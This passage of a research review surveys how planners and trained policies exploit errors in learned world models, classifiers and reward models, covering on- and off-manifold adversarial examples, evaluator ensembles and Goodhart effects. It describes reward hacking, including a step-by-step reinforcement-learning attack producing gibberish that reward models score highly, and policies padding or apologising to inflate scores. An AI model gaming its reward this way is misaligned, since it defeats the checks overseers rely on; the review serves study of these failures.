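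The fault on Metaworld lay mainly in the predictions. The cost separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94 when Jia and colleagues computed it from the images the simulator actually reached, but 0.54 when they computed it from the predicted images. A search four times larger lowered the predicted cost on 108 of 112 Metaworld tasks but solved 43 of them instead of 45. On Push-T, the same increase raised the number solved from 62 to 70 out of 96. With JEPA-WM on Metaworld, the larger search solved 34 tasks instead of 27, though chance could explain the difference.

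They also kept Push-T and the planner fixed and degraded only the world model, by storing its parameters less precisely. With DINO-WM, the share of failures due to scoring rose from 22% at full precision to 80% at 6 bits and 100% at 3 bits. This is good evidence that how planners fail depends on the model's accuracy as well as the type of task.

The two teams disagree about Wall. Jia and colleagues classed 19 of 25 DINO-WM failures on Wall as search failures, whereas Tian and colleagues found that the search kept abandoning good plans. The teams used separately trained versions of DINO-WM, which may explain the difference.

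Jia and colleagues also estimate how much overrating to expect from selection alone. If N plans are equally good and the model's errors on them are independent, normally distributed and of typical size σ, the best-looking plan looks better than it is by about σ√(2 log N). That is 4.3σ for 9,000 plans and 4.6σ for 36,000. Choosing from a larger pool therefore makes the overrating only slightly worse, and could hardly produce a decline as steep as the one on Wall. But CEM refits its distribution in every round instead of choosing from a fixed pool, which can move the search toward plans on which the model's errors are larger.

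### Which part of the system the planners exploited

Replanning hides many of these failures. Zhang and Li found that it raised JEPA-WM's success rate on PointMaze from 77.1% to 91.0%. But Boney and colleagues found that it made exploitation worse on Half-cheetah, where each search continued from the previous solution and so optimized the same plan for longer.

Most of the exploited errors were in predicting what the actions would do. Boney and colleagues gave their agents the correct reward function, so only the predictions could be wrong. In the image-based systems, the distance to the goal image can also be misleading. When Zhang and Li scored final candidates by their actual outcomes instead of the predicted ones, the ranking became nearly perfect on PointMaze but hardly improved on Push-T. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) describes a navigation task with good predictions but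 a poor distance measure. Beyond about 120 units from the goal, moving farther away improved a plan's score.

These planners' goals were positions and pictures, and a simulator could check whether the agent had reached them. None of the planners searched against a model of human values. When a forecast is wrong, the agent ends up somewhere unexpected and can replan from there. But if a value model overrated the outcome itself, the agent could arrive exactly where it had planned and see no error to correct.

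## Do exploited inputs look like ordinary data?

When a learned evaluator overrates an input, the error is off-manifold if the input is unlike anything in the training data, and on-manifold if it looks like an ordinary example. Keeping a planner close to familiar data protects it from off-manifold errors but not from on-manifold ones.

In a two-dimensional example, all natural pictures lie on a horizontal line across a plane, with cats on the left half and dogs on the right. A classifier divides the whole plane into a cat region and a dog region, but its training examples all lie on the line. The obvious boundary is vertical and crosses the line where the cats end. A boundary that crosses at the same place and then bends back to run just above the cats does equally well on every natural picture. With the bent boundary, a tiny step upward takes a cat picture into the dog region. This error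 is called off-manifold because no natural picture lies at that point.

An on-manifold error is a stretch of the line itself, among the cats, that the classifier labels "dog". A natural picture could fall there, but if the stretch is short enough, even a large test set will probably miss it.

A planner that has to stay close to ordinary data can't reach unusual inputs to which the value model gives too high a score, but it can still find inputs that look ordinary and are also scored too high.

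### Errors away from the data

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) proposed a picture close to the one on the plane. They argued that the boundary between two classes extends beyond the data and can lie very close to it. For linear classifiers, they showed that the boundary can tilt until it lies almost flat against the data without reducing accuracy, provided it tilts along a direction in which the data hardly varies.

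Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, suggested that training might produce such a boundary in two stages. It first pulls the boundary close to the whole data manifold, then pushes shallow dimples into it so that each training example ends up on the correct side. To test this, they split the changes made by ordinary attacks into a part along the manifold and a part at right angles to it. In their examples, the part at right angles was almost enough by itself to change the label, while the part along the manifold had almost no effect. An attack restricted to the manifold needed much larger changes, and those changes made visual sense. To turn an airplane into a bird, it recolored the plane and shortened its wings.

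These accounts explain why errors can lie close to the data. Salvatore and colleagues measured how much of the surrounding space a network gets wrong. For each class, they considered all inputs that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. To sample these inputs, they started with random pixel values and repeatedly adjusted them to raise the probability of the class, keeping every pixel within its permitted range, until the confidence passed 90%.

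They then estimated the number of dimensions in which the samples vary, using a measure called the participation ratio:

d = (λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

Here D is the number of pixel values, and each λ is the variance of the samples along one direction. The value of d is 1 when all the variation lies along a single direction and D when it is spread evenly over every direction.

CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and each photograph has 3,072 values. The set of inputs that a normally trained network confidently assigned to a class had about 3,060 dimensions, whereas the real photographs in a class had about 10. A second method, based on distances between neighboring samples, gave at least 500 for the network's sets and about 20 for the photographs. Samples from the network's sets looked like noise. The network is therefore confident that an enormous number of inputs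 are cats, though no person would call them that.

The result also holds for CLIP, a model that matches pictures to written descriptions. Its sets for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a meaningless string of letters each had more than 135,000 of the 150,528 possible dimensions.

Salvatore and colleagues connect these numbers to adversarial examples with an argument about distance. Suppose a shape has d dimensions inside a space of D dimensions, with every coordinate between 0 and 1. Choosing a different point on the shape can't bring it closer to a random point along the D − d directions in which the shape doesn't extend. The squared difference between two random coordinates averages 1/6, so these directions add (D − d)/6 to the expected squared distance. In the CIFAR-10 space, that is about 509 for a shape with 20 dimensions and 2 for a shape with 3,060. The expected squared distance between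 two random pictures is 512.

The directions in which the shape extends also add some distance, depending on its size. In a simulation with ellipsoids, the total squared distance fell from about 500 for shapes with few dimensions to about 50 for shapes that extended in every direction. Even 50 is large for an attack, since changing every value by 8/255 moves a picture by a squared distance of only about 3. The ellipsoids show why sets with more dimensions should be closer, but they don't explain distances as small as those in real attacks. In real networks, the squared distance from a random picture ranged from about 600 for the sets with the fewest dimensions to nearly zero for those with the most.

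Salvatore and colleagues also compared 18 networks that differed in resistance to attack. The more resistant a network was, the fewer dimensions its sets had, but even the most resistant network's sets had about 250. In a network that labels 71% of pictures correctly under attack, the sets for horses, dogs and deer had between 80 and 140 dimensions, and samples from them were recognizable. In a network that labels 43% correctly under attack, the set for every class had at least 1,397 dimensions, and none of the samples were recognizable.

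This is good evidence that most of the space around natural pictures is full of confident errors, but weaker evidence that the number of dimensions causes the vulnerability. The sampling stops at the first confident point, so if a set lies close to every random starting picture, the samples will be nearly random pictures too and will vary in nearly every direction. The dimension and the distance therefore partly measure the same thing.

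### Errors among ordinary data

If all errors were off-manifold, a search that stayed on the manifold would be safe. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) tested whether they are, using data whose manifold was known exactly. Each input was a point in 500 dimensions on one of two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the network had to tell which sphere the point was on. Every point on either sphere was equally likely to appear as data, so any error on a sphere was on-manifold.

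A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new test points. An attack that followed the gradient toward a wrong answer, moving the point back onto its sphere after every step, still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points on the inner sphere. The closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Errors this rare can be this close because of the geometry of high-dimensional spheres. Pick any point on the inner sphere and call it the north pole. In 500 dimensions, almost all of the sphere's surface lies very near the equator, since a random point's height above or below it is typically 1/√500, or about 0.045. Suppose a network gets 1% of the surface wrong. To keep the errors as far as possible from everything else, gather them all in a cap around the pole. But a cap covering 1% of the surface has to reach down to a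 height of about 0.10, so it is still close to most points. Gilmer and colleagues proved that no other arrangement does better. For an error rate μ in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability μ. An error rate of 1% gives a distance of 0.10, and one in a billion gives 0.27. Making errors ten million times rarer therefore moves them less than three times as far away.

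A simpler network, whose boundary is always an ellipsoid, learned a perfect boundary from 50 million training points. When trained on only a million, it still made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of the 500 numbers that set the ellipsoid's shape were wrong, and on-manifold adversarial examples existed. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* remarks that a person would not need a million examples to notice that every point is at one of two distances from the center.

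When Gilmer and colleagues repeated the experiment with fewer than 100 dimensions, their attack no longer found any errors. Natural pictures of one kind of object vary in far fewer dimensions than that, so the spheres may exaggerate the problem for pictures. For handwritten digits, they found that a hypothetical set of errors covering 1% of the digits could lie at an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. The errors of an ordinary network, which got 0.7% of the digits wrong, were much closer, at 1.3. The geometry therefore doesn't require errors on digits to be as close as they are.

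Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) extend this doubt to larger pictures in a reply, *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They shrank the same photographs to several sizes and examined how each class was spread out. Theories of this kind assume that a class is spread fairly smoothly over the input space. The real classes occupied tiny parts of that space, and their share shrank exponentially as the resolution rose, so the theories' proofs do not apply to them. But attacks still became easier at higher resolutions. The researchers leave open whether the cause is the geometry, the data or the design of the networks.

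Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, compared both kinds of error in the same networks. They made pictures of the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts, randomly shifting, slanting, resizing and rotating each letter. Because they generated these pictures themselves, they could calculate how far any altered picture was from the manifold. They also used pictures of handwritten characters, clothing and faces, but had to approximate the manifold for those.

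Stutz and colleagues first ran the usual attack, which changes pixels. For the letters, the closest point on the manifold to the altered picture was almost always the original picture, so the attack had moved almost at right angles to the manifold. They then ran an attack that could change only the settings that generate a picture, such as a letter's slant, so that the result was another picture of the same letter. This attack also found errors, though they report that these errors were much harder to find. It made changes that a person might make, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover.

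Stutz and colleagues trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 pictures. With more pictures, the networks made fewer mistakes on ordinary test data and the on-manifold attack succeeded less often, but the success rate of the pixel attack hardly changed. They conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary failures to generalize. The pattern was clearest for the letters and handwritten characters. On the faces, the approximate manifold was poor, and most of the supposedly on-manifold examples did not look realistic.

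More data therefore helps against on-manifold errors, and an ordinary test gives some warning of them. But that warning can be very limited. In the spheres experiment, a network that made no errors in 20 million tests still had an error close to almost every point.

A more recent experiment suggests that training against pixel attacks does not remove errors near the manifold either. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) took four classifiers with strong resistance to such attacks. They searched an image generator's possible outputs for pictures that two of the classifiers would confidently label differently, such as one labeling a picture a lion and the other a race car. The search, which works much like a cross-entropy planner, produced 1,008 pictures. People labeled these pictures consistently, although not all of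 them looked natural.

Each picture went to ten people, who chose between the two labels. The majority choice of the other participants predicted an individual's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, while the four classifiers predicted it 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The two classifiers paired on a picture always disagree about it, so exactly one of them matches any given choice, and the average has to be 50%. All four were near that average, so none was clearly closer to human judgment than the others. A fairer comparison uses 17 other resistant classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

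*Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes a 2018 comment in which the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that training would leave "weird squiggles" in what a model learns. Some inputs would then look typical of the training data but still produce the wrong result, which would make these errors hard to filter out. The essay is more hopeful than Yudkowsky that better training methods can remove the squiggles.

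### Gibberish that a reward model prefers

Reward models have off-manifold errors too, and some are very large. Reward models are trained mostly on readable responses, so strings of unrelated word fragments are far from the manifold. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) searched for such strings that score highly. Their main target was a reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of how well reward models judge responses.

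The attack works as follows:

1. A language model writes a response to a request, as a sequence of tokens (the words and word fragments that language models read and write).
2. A fixed random table replaces each token with another, which turns the response into gibberish.
3. The reward model scores the gibberish as an answer to the original request.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to make high-scoring gibberish more likely, and the process repeats.

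The attacker needs only the reward model's scores. Zhang and colleagues trained the attacker on 10,000 requests and tested it on 100 others, with eight responses to each. They compared the results with answers by GPT-5, an OpenAI model.

| Responses | Average score | Share that beat GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | – |
| Tokens chosen at random | −3.42 | 0% |
| Gibberish from the random table, before training | −18.15 | 1.1% |
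| Gibberish from the random table, after training | +43.78 | 100% |

One request was for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The winning response was a series of repeated programming terms mixed with fragments of several languages. It scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63.

Random tokens and the random table's output before training both scored far below GPT-5's answers. The reward model therefore does not give text a high score just for being unfamiliar. The random table stayed the same throughout, so the gain of about 62 points came entirely from the search. Most gibberish gets a low score, but some very rare gibberish gets an extremely high one, and a search guided by the scores can find it.

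This also means that testing a reward model on random gibberish would give false reassurance, and testing it on short pieces of the high-scoring gibberish might too. Zhang and colleagues tried the other version of the attack, which swapped tokens differently and reached an average score of 33.64, then cut the responses short and scored them again. The average was only about 7 at 1,792 tokens, but jumped above 30 at the full length of 2,048. Both versions of the attack also worked on a second reward model, built on a different language model.

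The attacker was less constrained than a language model in ordinary training in two ways. Because of the table, it produced gibberish from the start, whereas a normal model starts with readable text and would rarely produce gibberish that training could reinforce. Zhang and colleagues also switched off the usual KL divergence penalty, which discourages a model from moving far from its starting point.

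As a rough calculation, if the starting model gave each of the 2,048 tokens a probability of one in a million, a policy that always produced this response would have a divergence of about 2,048 × 13.8, or 28,000. The gibberish scored about 26 points higher than GPT-5's answers on average, so a penalty of just 0.001 points per unit of divergence would cancel its advantage. The real divergence would be smaller, because language models give a phrase higher probability as it keeps repeating, but even a weak penalty would make gibberish much less rewarding. It would do less to stop readable exploits, such as padding a response.

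### Which errors a planner will meet

An unconstrained planner should mostly encounter off-manifold errors, because there are far more of them and they are usually closer. It also tends to start from random action sequences, which are already unlike recorded behavior, much as the gibberish attacker started outside readable text. The Half-cheetah experiments fit this expectation, since a penalty on unfamiliar plans was enough to fix the gradient-based planner.

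A planner can be kept close to familiar data by a penalty, or by having a generator trained on real examples propose its plans. The errors it finds should then be mostly on-manifold. The bad plans that Tian and colleagues found on the Cube task seem to be of this kind, which would explain why action limits and novelty tests did little against them.

How dangerous the remaining errors are depends on how many ways ordinary plans can vary. If they vary in only a few ways, a well-trained evaluator may have almost no errors that the planner can reach, and more training data should reduce them further. If they vary in hundreds of ways, as on the spheres, a planner may find an error close to almost any plan it starts from, even when millions of tests have found none. A constraint also prevents the planner from choosing a good plan that is unlike anything in the data. Loosening the constraint to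 allow such plans lets the planner reach some of the off-manifold errors again.

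## Are adversarial examples meaningless errors or real patterns in the data?

A model's errors on adversarial examples may be accidents of training, or they may come from patterns that people can't see but that predict the right answer on ordinary data. Accidents should vary from one trained model to the next, so a second value model could catch the errors of the first. A pattern in the data can mislead every model trained on it, so a second value model trained on the same data might make the same errors.

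Adversarial examples often transfer between models. A picture altered to fool one classifier tends to fool others, which may even give it the same wrong label. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* notes that this is hard to explain if adversarial examples are bugs, since two hastily written programs are unlikely to contain the same bug.

### Patterns that are useful but easy to reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that many adversarial examples exploit real patterns. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1, they distinguish:

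- **Useful features:** f is ρ-useful if the average of y · f(x) over the data is at least ρ, for some ρ above zero.
- **Robustly useful features:** f is γ-robustly useful if the average of y · f(x + δ) is still at least γ, for some γ above zero, when an attacker picks the worst permitted change δ for each input.
- **Useful, non-robust features:** f is useful, but an attacker can push that average below zero.

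For example, suppose each of a picture's 3,072 values averages 0.02 above mid-gray in dog pictures and 0.02 below it in cat pictures, with independent random variation of typical size 0.25. A single value is almost useless for telling dogs from cats, but the sum of all the differences from mid-gray averages +61 for dogs and −61 for cats and typically varies by only 14, so its sign is almost always right. An attacker who may change each value by 8/255 can move the sum by 96. This shifts the average for dogs to −35 and makes the sign wrong more than 99% of the time. The attack exploits a real pattern in the data, and training that rewards only accuracy does not discourage a classifier from using that pattern.

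### Removing the non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues first tried to build a version of CIFAR-10 without non-robust features:

1. Adversarially train a network, so that it relies mainly on robust features.
2. For each training picture, record the activations (internal values) in the network's last layer before the output.
3. Take another training picture at random and adjust its pixels until it produces nearly the same activations.
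4. Give the result the label of the picture from step 2.
5. Train a new network on the results in the ordinary way, without attacks.

The random starting picture is unrelated to the label, so whatever remains of it can't help the new network. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a normally trained network in step 1. They then attacked all the networks, limiting the square root of the summed squared pixel changes to ε.

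| Training | No attack | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on the original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on the original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, on pictures rebuilt from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, on pictures rebuilt from the normal network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training therefore produced some resistance to attacks when the pictures contained mostly robust features. But at the larger attack size, the new network was less than a third as accurate as the adversarially trained one.

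### Learning from pictures that look mislabeled

The better-known experiment does the opposite, leaving non-robust features as the only reliable guide to the label:

1. Take a training picture, such as a dog, and choose a wrong class, such as "frog".
2. Change the picture slightly, with ε at 0.5, until a normally trained network labels it "frog".
3. Record its label as "frog", although people still see a dog.
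4. Do this for the whole training set, train a new network on the result, and test it on normal pictures with correct labels.

Ilyas and colleagues chose the wrong classes at random in one version of the experiment and shifted each class to the next in a fixed order in another. They used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine broad classes.

| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on normal Restricted ImageNet pictures |
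|---|---|---|
| Original pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The shifted version is the harder test because every picture of a dog is labeled "frog". A network that learned from the visible content of the pictures would label normal dogs as frogs and get nearly everything wrong. The new network gave the shifted label to only 16.2% of normal test pictures and the correct label to 43.7%. The tiny changes that made the first network classify a dog as a frog must therefore have contained something typical of real frogs.

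The result reversed when an adversarially trained network guided the changes instead. The new network gave the correct label 5.8% of the time and the shifted label 65.5% of the time.

Real patterns would also explain transfer. Networks trained on similar photographs pick up similar non-robust features, so a change that reverses a feature for one network reverses it for the others. To check this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the shifted pictures. The first network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from these pictures.

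### Examples that are only bugs

In August 2019, the online journal *Distill* published a set of replies, which Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues answered in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019). Some replies offered other explanations of the mislabeled-picture result. In *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), Goh calculated that faint traces of robust features could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy in the random-label version. Engstrom and colleagues accepted that such leakage is possible in that version, but not in the shifted version, where the visible features point to the wrong class.

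In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network on unaltered pictures whose labels were all wrong, and it too learned to classify normal pictures. Wallace concluded that the original result is a special case of learning from errors. Engstrom and colleagues replied that a model's errors can reflect real patterns in the data. If a model mistakes a horse on grass for a frog, a network trained on that mistake can learn that frogs often appear against green backgrounds.

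Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that meaningless errors exist as well. Nakkiran trained ten extra networks on the same photographs and designed an attack that had to fool one target network while the ten others kept giving the correct label. This steers the attack away from patterns that the networks share. With changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, the results were:

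| | Ordinary attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the target network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Also fools a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Normal test accuracy after training on the shifted pictures | 23.7% | 2.5% |

The newly trained network was not one of the ten, so the attack had found errors specific to its target. Other networks learned nothing useful from them.

Nakkiran also built a task in which the data contain no fragile pattern. Each picture is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel value. But when a network was trained until it had memorized the wrong labels, changes of 0.01 were enough to flip its answer on almost all test pictures. The same network was robust if training stopped after one pass through the data.

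Another objection, from Nakkiran, was that the definition of useful, non-robust features is vacuous, because for any robust feature one can construct a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, built a feature that meets the definition by adding a useless, fragile part to a useful, robust one. Engstrom and colleagues conceded that the definition allows such features, but pointed out that they can't explain the experiment's result. If attacks reversed only the useless parts, a network trained on the shifted pictures could not have learned to classify normal ones.

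They also said they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples are features, only that fixing bugs will not be enough, because attacks can also use real patterns. They took Nakkiran's result as further support for the link between real patterns and transfer, since the examples that did not transfer were also the ones networks could not learn from.

Nakkiran concluded that the kind of error an attack finds depends on how it searches. A planner with one value model has no other models to steer away from, so its search is closer to the ordinary attack, which often found errors that other networks shared. But these experiments used gradients and images, so they don't show what mix of errors a sampling planner would find.

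### Shortcuts tied to one kind of training

A pattern can predict labels without capturing much about what a picture shows. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes non-robust features entangled with meaningful ones from those that are just dataset artifacts. It argues that the entangled features may be less alien than adversarial changes make them look.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) are more skeptical in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They tested whether the patterns remain useful when a network learns in a different way. Besides ordinary training with labels, they used three methods that learn from pictures alone, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture. They trained networks on versions of CIFAR-10 containing only robust or only non-robust features, then measured how well a simple classifier could use what each network had learned. In the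 worst case among the four methods, robust features gave 79.1% of the accuracy that natural pictures gave, and non-robust features gave only 30.7%.

Adversarial examples also transferred well between different network designs trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the network design was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for a particular kind of training. They also used a stronger attack to test networks trained on the "robust" pictures. With the worst of the four training methods, the network labeled only 0.23% of pictures correctly under this attack. That weakens the claim that removing fragile patterns from the data is enough to make a network robust.

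### Features that share the same neurons

More recent work studies how networks represent features internally. A network can represent a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. When it represents more features than the layer has dimensions, which researchers call superposition, the directions can't all be at right angles. Activating one feature then slightly activates others, which researchers call interference.

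Suppose one feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 others. A normal picture might fully activate two of those, which adds only 0.2 to the feature's reading. An attacker who activates all 50 at a strength of 0.2 adds 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1, as much as if the feature were present.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. When features appeared more rarely, the networks packed in more of them, which is called superposition, and generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, an image classifier, attacked pictures activated about 2.8 times as many features in the last layer as normal ones did. Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in a real classifier, so they could not measure how much of its vulnerability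 superposition causes.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a small network whose correct answer they could calculate for any input. When it had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With fewer dimensions, the attacks worked. When features occurred independently, separately trained networks arranged them differently, and 5% of attacks transferred between networks. When the data strongly determined which features occurred together, the networks arranged them almost identically, and 98% transferred. Image classifiers trained from different random starting points also developed similar patterns of interference. Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition, where a network represents more features than it has dimensions, is sufficient for vulnerability but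 not necessary.

Interference comes from how a network compresses its features, but the data can determine that compression, so independently trained networks may make the same errors. This suggests that such errors are neither random bugs nor useful patterns. Interference could also explain why networks learn from mislabeled pictures, because on Gorton and Lewis's account, the adversarial changes combine many features that are each useful on normal pictures.

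*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) tries to join the two explanations. In a small network with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak ones, leaving fewer features to pack. But the setup almost guaranteed this result, because the weak features never exceeded 0.2, while the attacks could make a change of about 1.

Ilyas and colleagues claimed that ordinary attacks on image classifiers often exploit patterns that also help classify normal images, and this has held up. The title of their paper, "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", is too broad, because some adversarial examples are bugs. Researchers still disagree about how far the useful patterns reflect the world rather than one way of training.

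### Evaluators that share their errors

If a value model's error comes from relying on a real pattern, more data of the same kind will not remove it. In nearly all recordings of a cleaning robot, a room with no visible dirt is clean, and a million more such recordings would only confirm the pattern. To teach the model that a room can look clean without being clean, the training data would have to include rooms with dirt hidden under the rug. Errors from memorized noise are easier to fix, since more data or less overfitting should reduce them.

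The cause also affects how much protection an ensemble offers. An ensemble is a group of separately trained evaluators whose scores a planner combines, for example by averaging. Suppose K evaluators each make errors of typical size σ, and the correlation between any two evaluators' errors is r. The average score then has an error of typical size

σ · √( r + (1 − r)/K )

If the errors are independent (r = 0), averaging five evaluators reduces the error to 0.45σ, and averaging 100 reduces it to 0.10σ. If r = 0.5, averaging five reduces it to 0.77σ, and averaging 100 only to 0.71σ. The error may be larger when a planner searches for the highest average score, because the search favors plans that all the evaluators overrate.

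Another safeguard is to distrust plans on which the evaluators disagree. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that disagreement reveals errors specific to one evaluator but not errors they all share.

Experiments have found both meaningless errors and real patterns. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes errors in a small simulated task. Single reward models gave spuriously high rewards in unfamiliar situations, and new agents trained on those rewards failed. When the rewards were averaged across five models, every new agent did at least as well as the agent whose experience the reward models were trained on. The spurious rewards differed between models, as meaningless errors should, so averaging reduced them.

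For language models, *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that ensembles of reward models were much harder to exploit than single ones, but that training still exploited errors that all the members shared. Ensembles worked better when their members had differed since pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, than when they differed only in the final stage. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that adversarial examples transfer poorly between training methods. Evaluators trained in different ways may protect a planner better than copies that differ only in their random starting points.

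Using models from different developers is not always enough. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), four language models from different developers judged a model's solutions to school mathematics problems, and training rewarded the model for convincing them on average. Accuracy rose at first, then fell with longer training while the reward kept rising. One of the four judges was the model being trained, so the judges were not fully independent of it.

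### Whether learned functions are arbitrary

Some arguments for AI risk compare training data to a few points on a page. Many different curves pass through the same points, so a system that behaves well in training could behave in almost any way elsewhere. In a 2026 online debate, one critic argued that the work of Ilyas and colleagues counts against this picture. When image classifiers differ from what their designers had in mind, it is often because they have learned predictive patterns that people overlook. The critic added that training favors simple functions, and that separately trained networks often develop similar internal representations. On this view, researchers can study in advance how a network's data and design affect what it learns.

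An opponent replied that this does not help developers who can't see all the patterns in their data, because the system will fit the hidden patterns as well as the intended ones and may end up with values nobody wanted. The critic agreed that nobody knows how to train a system to have the full range of human values, but said this is a different problem from arbitrariness.

The critic is right about the distinction, and the transfer results support it. But predictable errors can still be harmful, and their regularity makes ensembles less useful. If training reliably finds the same patterns, developers can study a model's errors before they use it. But a second value model trained on the same data may then approve a bad plan that exploits the first, whereas it would probably reject the plan if training were chaotic.

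## When does optimizing a flawed reward model stop helping?

Optimizing against a flawed reward model often improves a language model's responses for a while. Whether the improvement then slows, stops or reverses depends on how the reward model's errors are distributed and how far the optimization goes.

### Features that predict approval

Preference data record which of two responses a person preferred, but not why. The usual training method relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the scores of two responses, r(A) and r(B), into a probability that people prefer A:

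P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. Suppose people prefer the longer of two responses 60% of the time, because longer responses tend to contain more information. If a reward model can detect length but not information, the best fit scores the longer response higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. This is useful as long as longer responses contain more information, but a language model trained against those scores can raise its score by padding its responses.

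Length is then a non-robust feature like those Ilyas and colleagues found in pictures. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, list other features that policies exploit, including formatting, emojis and certain stock phrases. They also describe a training run that collapsed. The reward model had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies, so the policy kept apologizing. Apologies suit some responses, such as one that corrects a mistake, so people may have had good reason to prefer the apologetic responses in the training data.

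*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of such exploits, with 1,203 pairs of good and flawed responses covering 13 kinds of flaw. For 784 of the pairs, two lawyers drafted or revised questions and good answers about law, policy and compliance. A language model then rewrote each answer to add a single flaw while keeping its length and structure. The flawed versions were 1% longer on average, so length can't explain much of the result. The other pairs came from an existing test.

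Eight open reward models scored the good response higher in 68% to 84% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The results varied widely between flaws:

| Flaw | Good response preferred, worst model | Good response preferred, best model |
|---|---|---|
| Drops caveats such as "likely" | 21% | 77% |
| Cites invented cases or statutes | 34% | 98% |
| Answers a similar but different question | 45% | 90% |
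| Omits part of a legal test | 46% | 79% |
| Bends the reasoning toward what the user wants | 51% | 99% |
| States factual errors confidently | 62% | 81% |
| Reverses who has to prove the case | 87% | 100% |

Larger models were not reliably better. One with 20 billion parameters did worse overall than one with 3 billion.

Liu and colleagues also looked for these weaknesses inside the models. Each model computes a list of activations for a response, and the score is a weighted sum of them. For three or four of the flaws that a model handled worst, they took the pairs that had fooled it and averaged the difference in activations between the flawed and the good response, which gave one direction per flaw. They then removed different directions from the weights and tested the models on new pairs with the same flaws. Before any change, the models preferred the good response in 62% of these pairs.

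- Removing a single direction for general style, such as polish and elaboration, lowered that share by 0.8 percentage points.
- Removing only the part of each flaw's direction that was unrelated to style raised it by 5.3 points.
- Removing the full directions raised it by 16.7 points.

The exploits therefore lie along several directions, and correcting for polish alone would miss most of them. The evidence is somewhat rough because each direction came from only about nine pairs on average. Liu and colleagues also did not train a policy against the edited models, and such a policy might have exploited flaws that the benchmark doesn't cover.

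### When more selection still helps

A benchmark of fixed pairs can reveal a reward model's errors, but not how much harm they do under optimization. In 2018 Manheim and Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four mechanisms, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarizes. Two are especially useful here.

Regressional Goodhart occurs because the score and the goal are imperfectly correlated. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will get players who are worse than their height suggests, but still better than average. Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization leaves the range in which the correlation held. For example, some people are extremely tall because of a medical condition that makes it hard to run.

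For regressional Goodhart, write the score as true value plus error, S = V + e. Assume that V and e are independent and normally distributed, and measure each from its own average. Their variances are σ_V² and σ_e². The expected true value of an option with score s follows in three steps:

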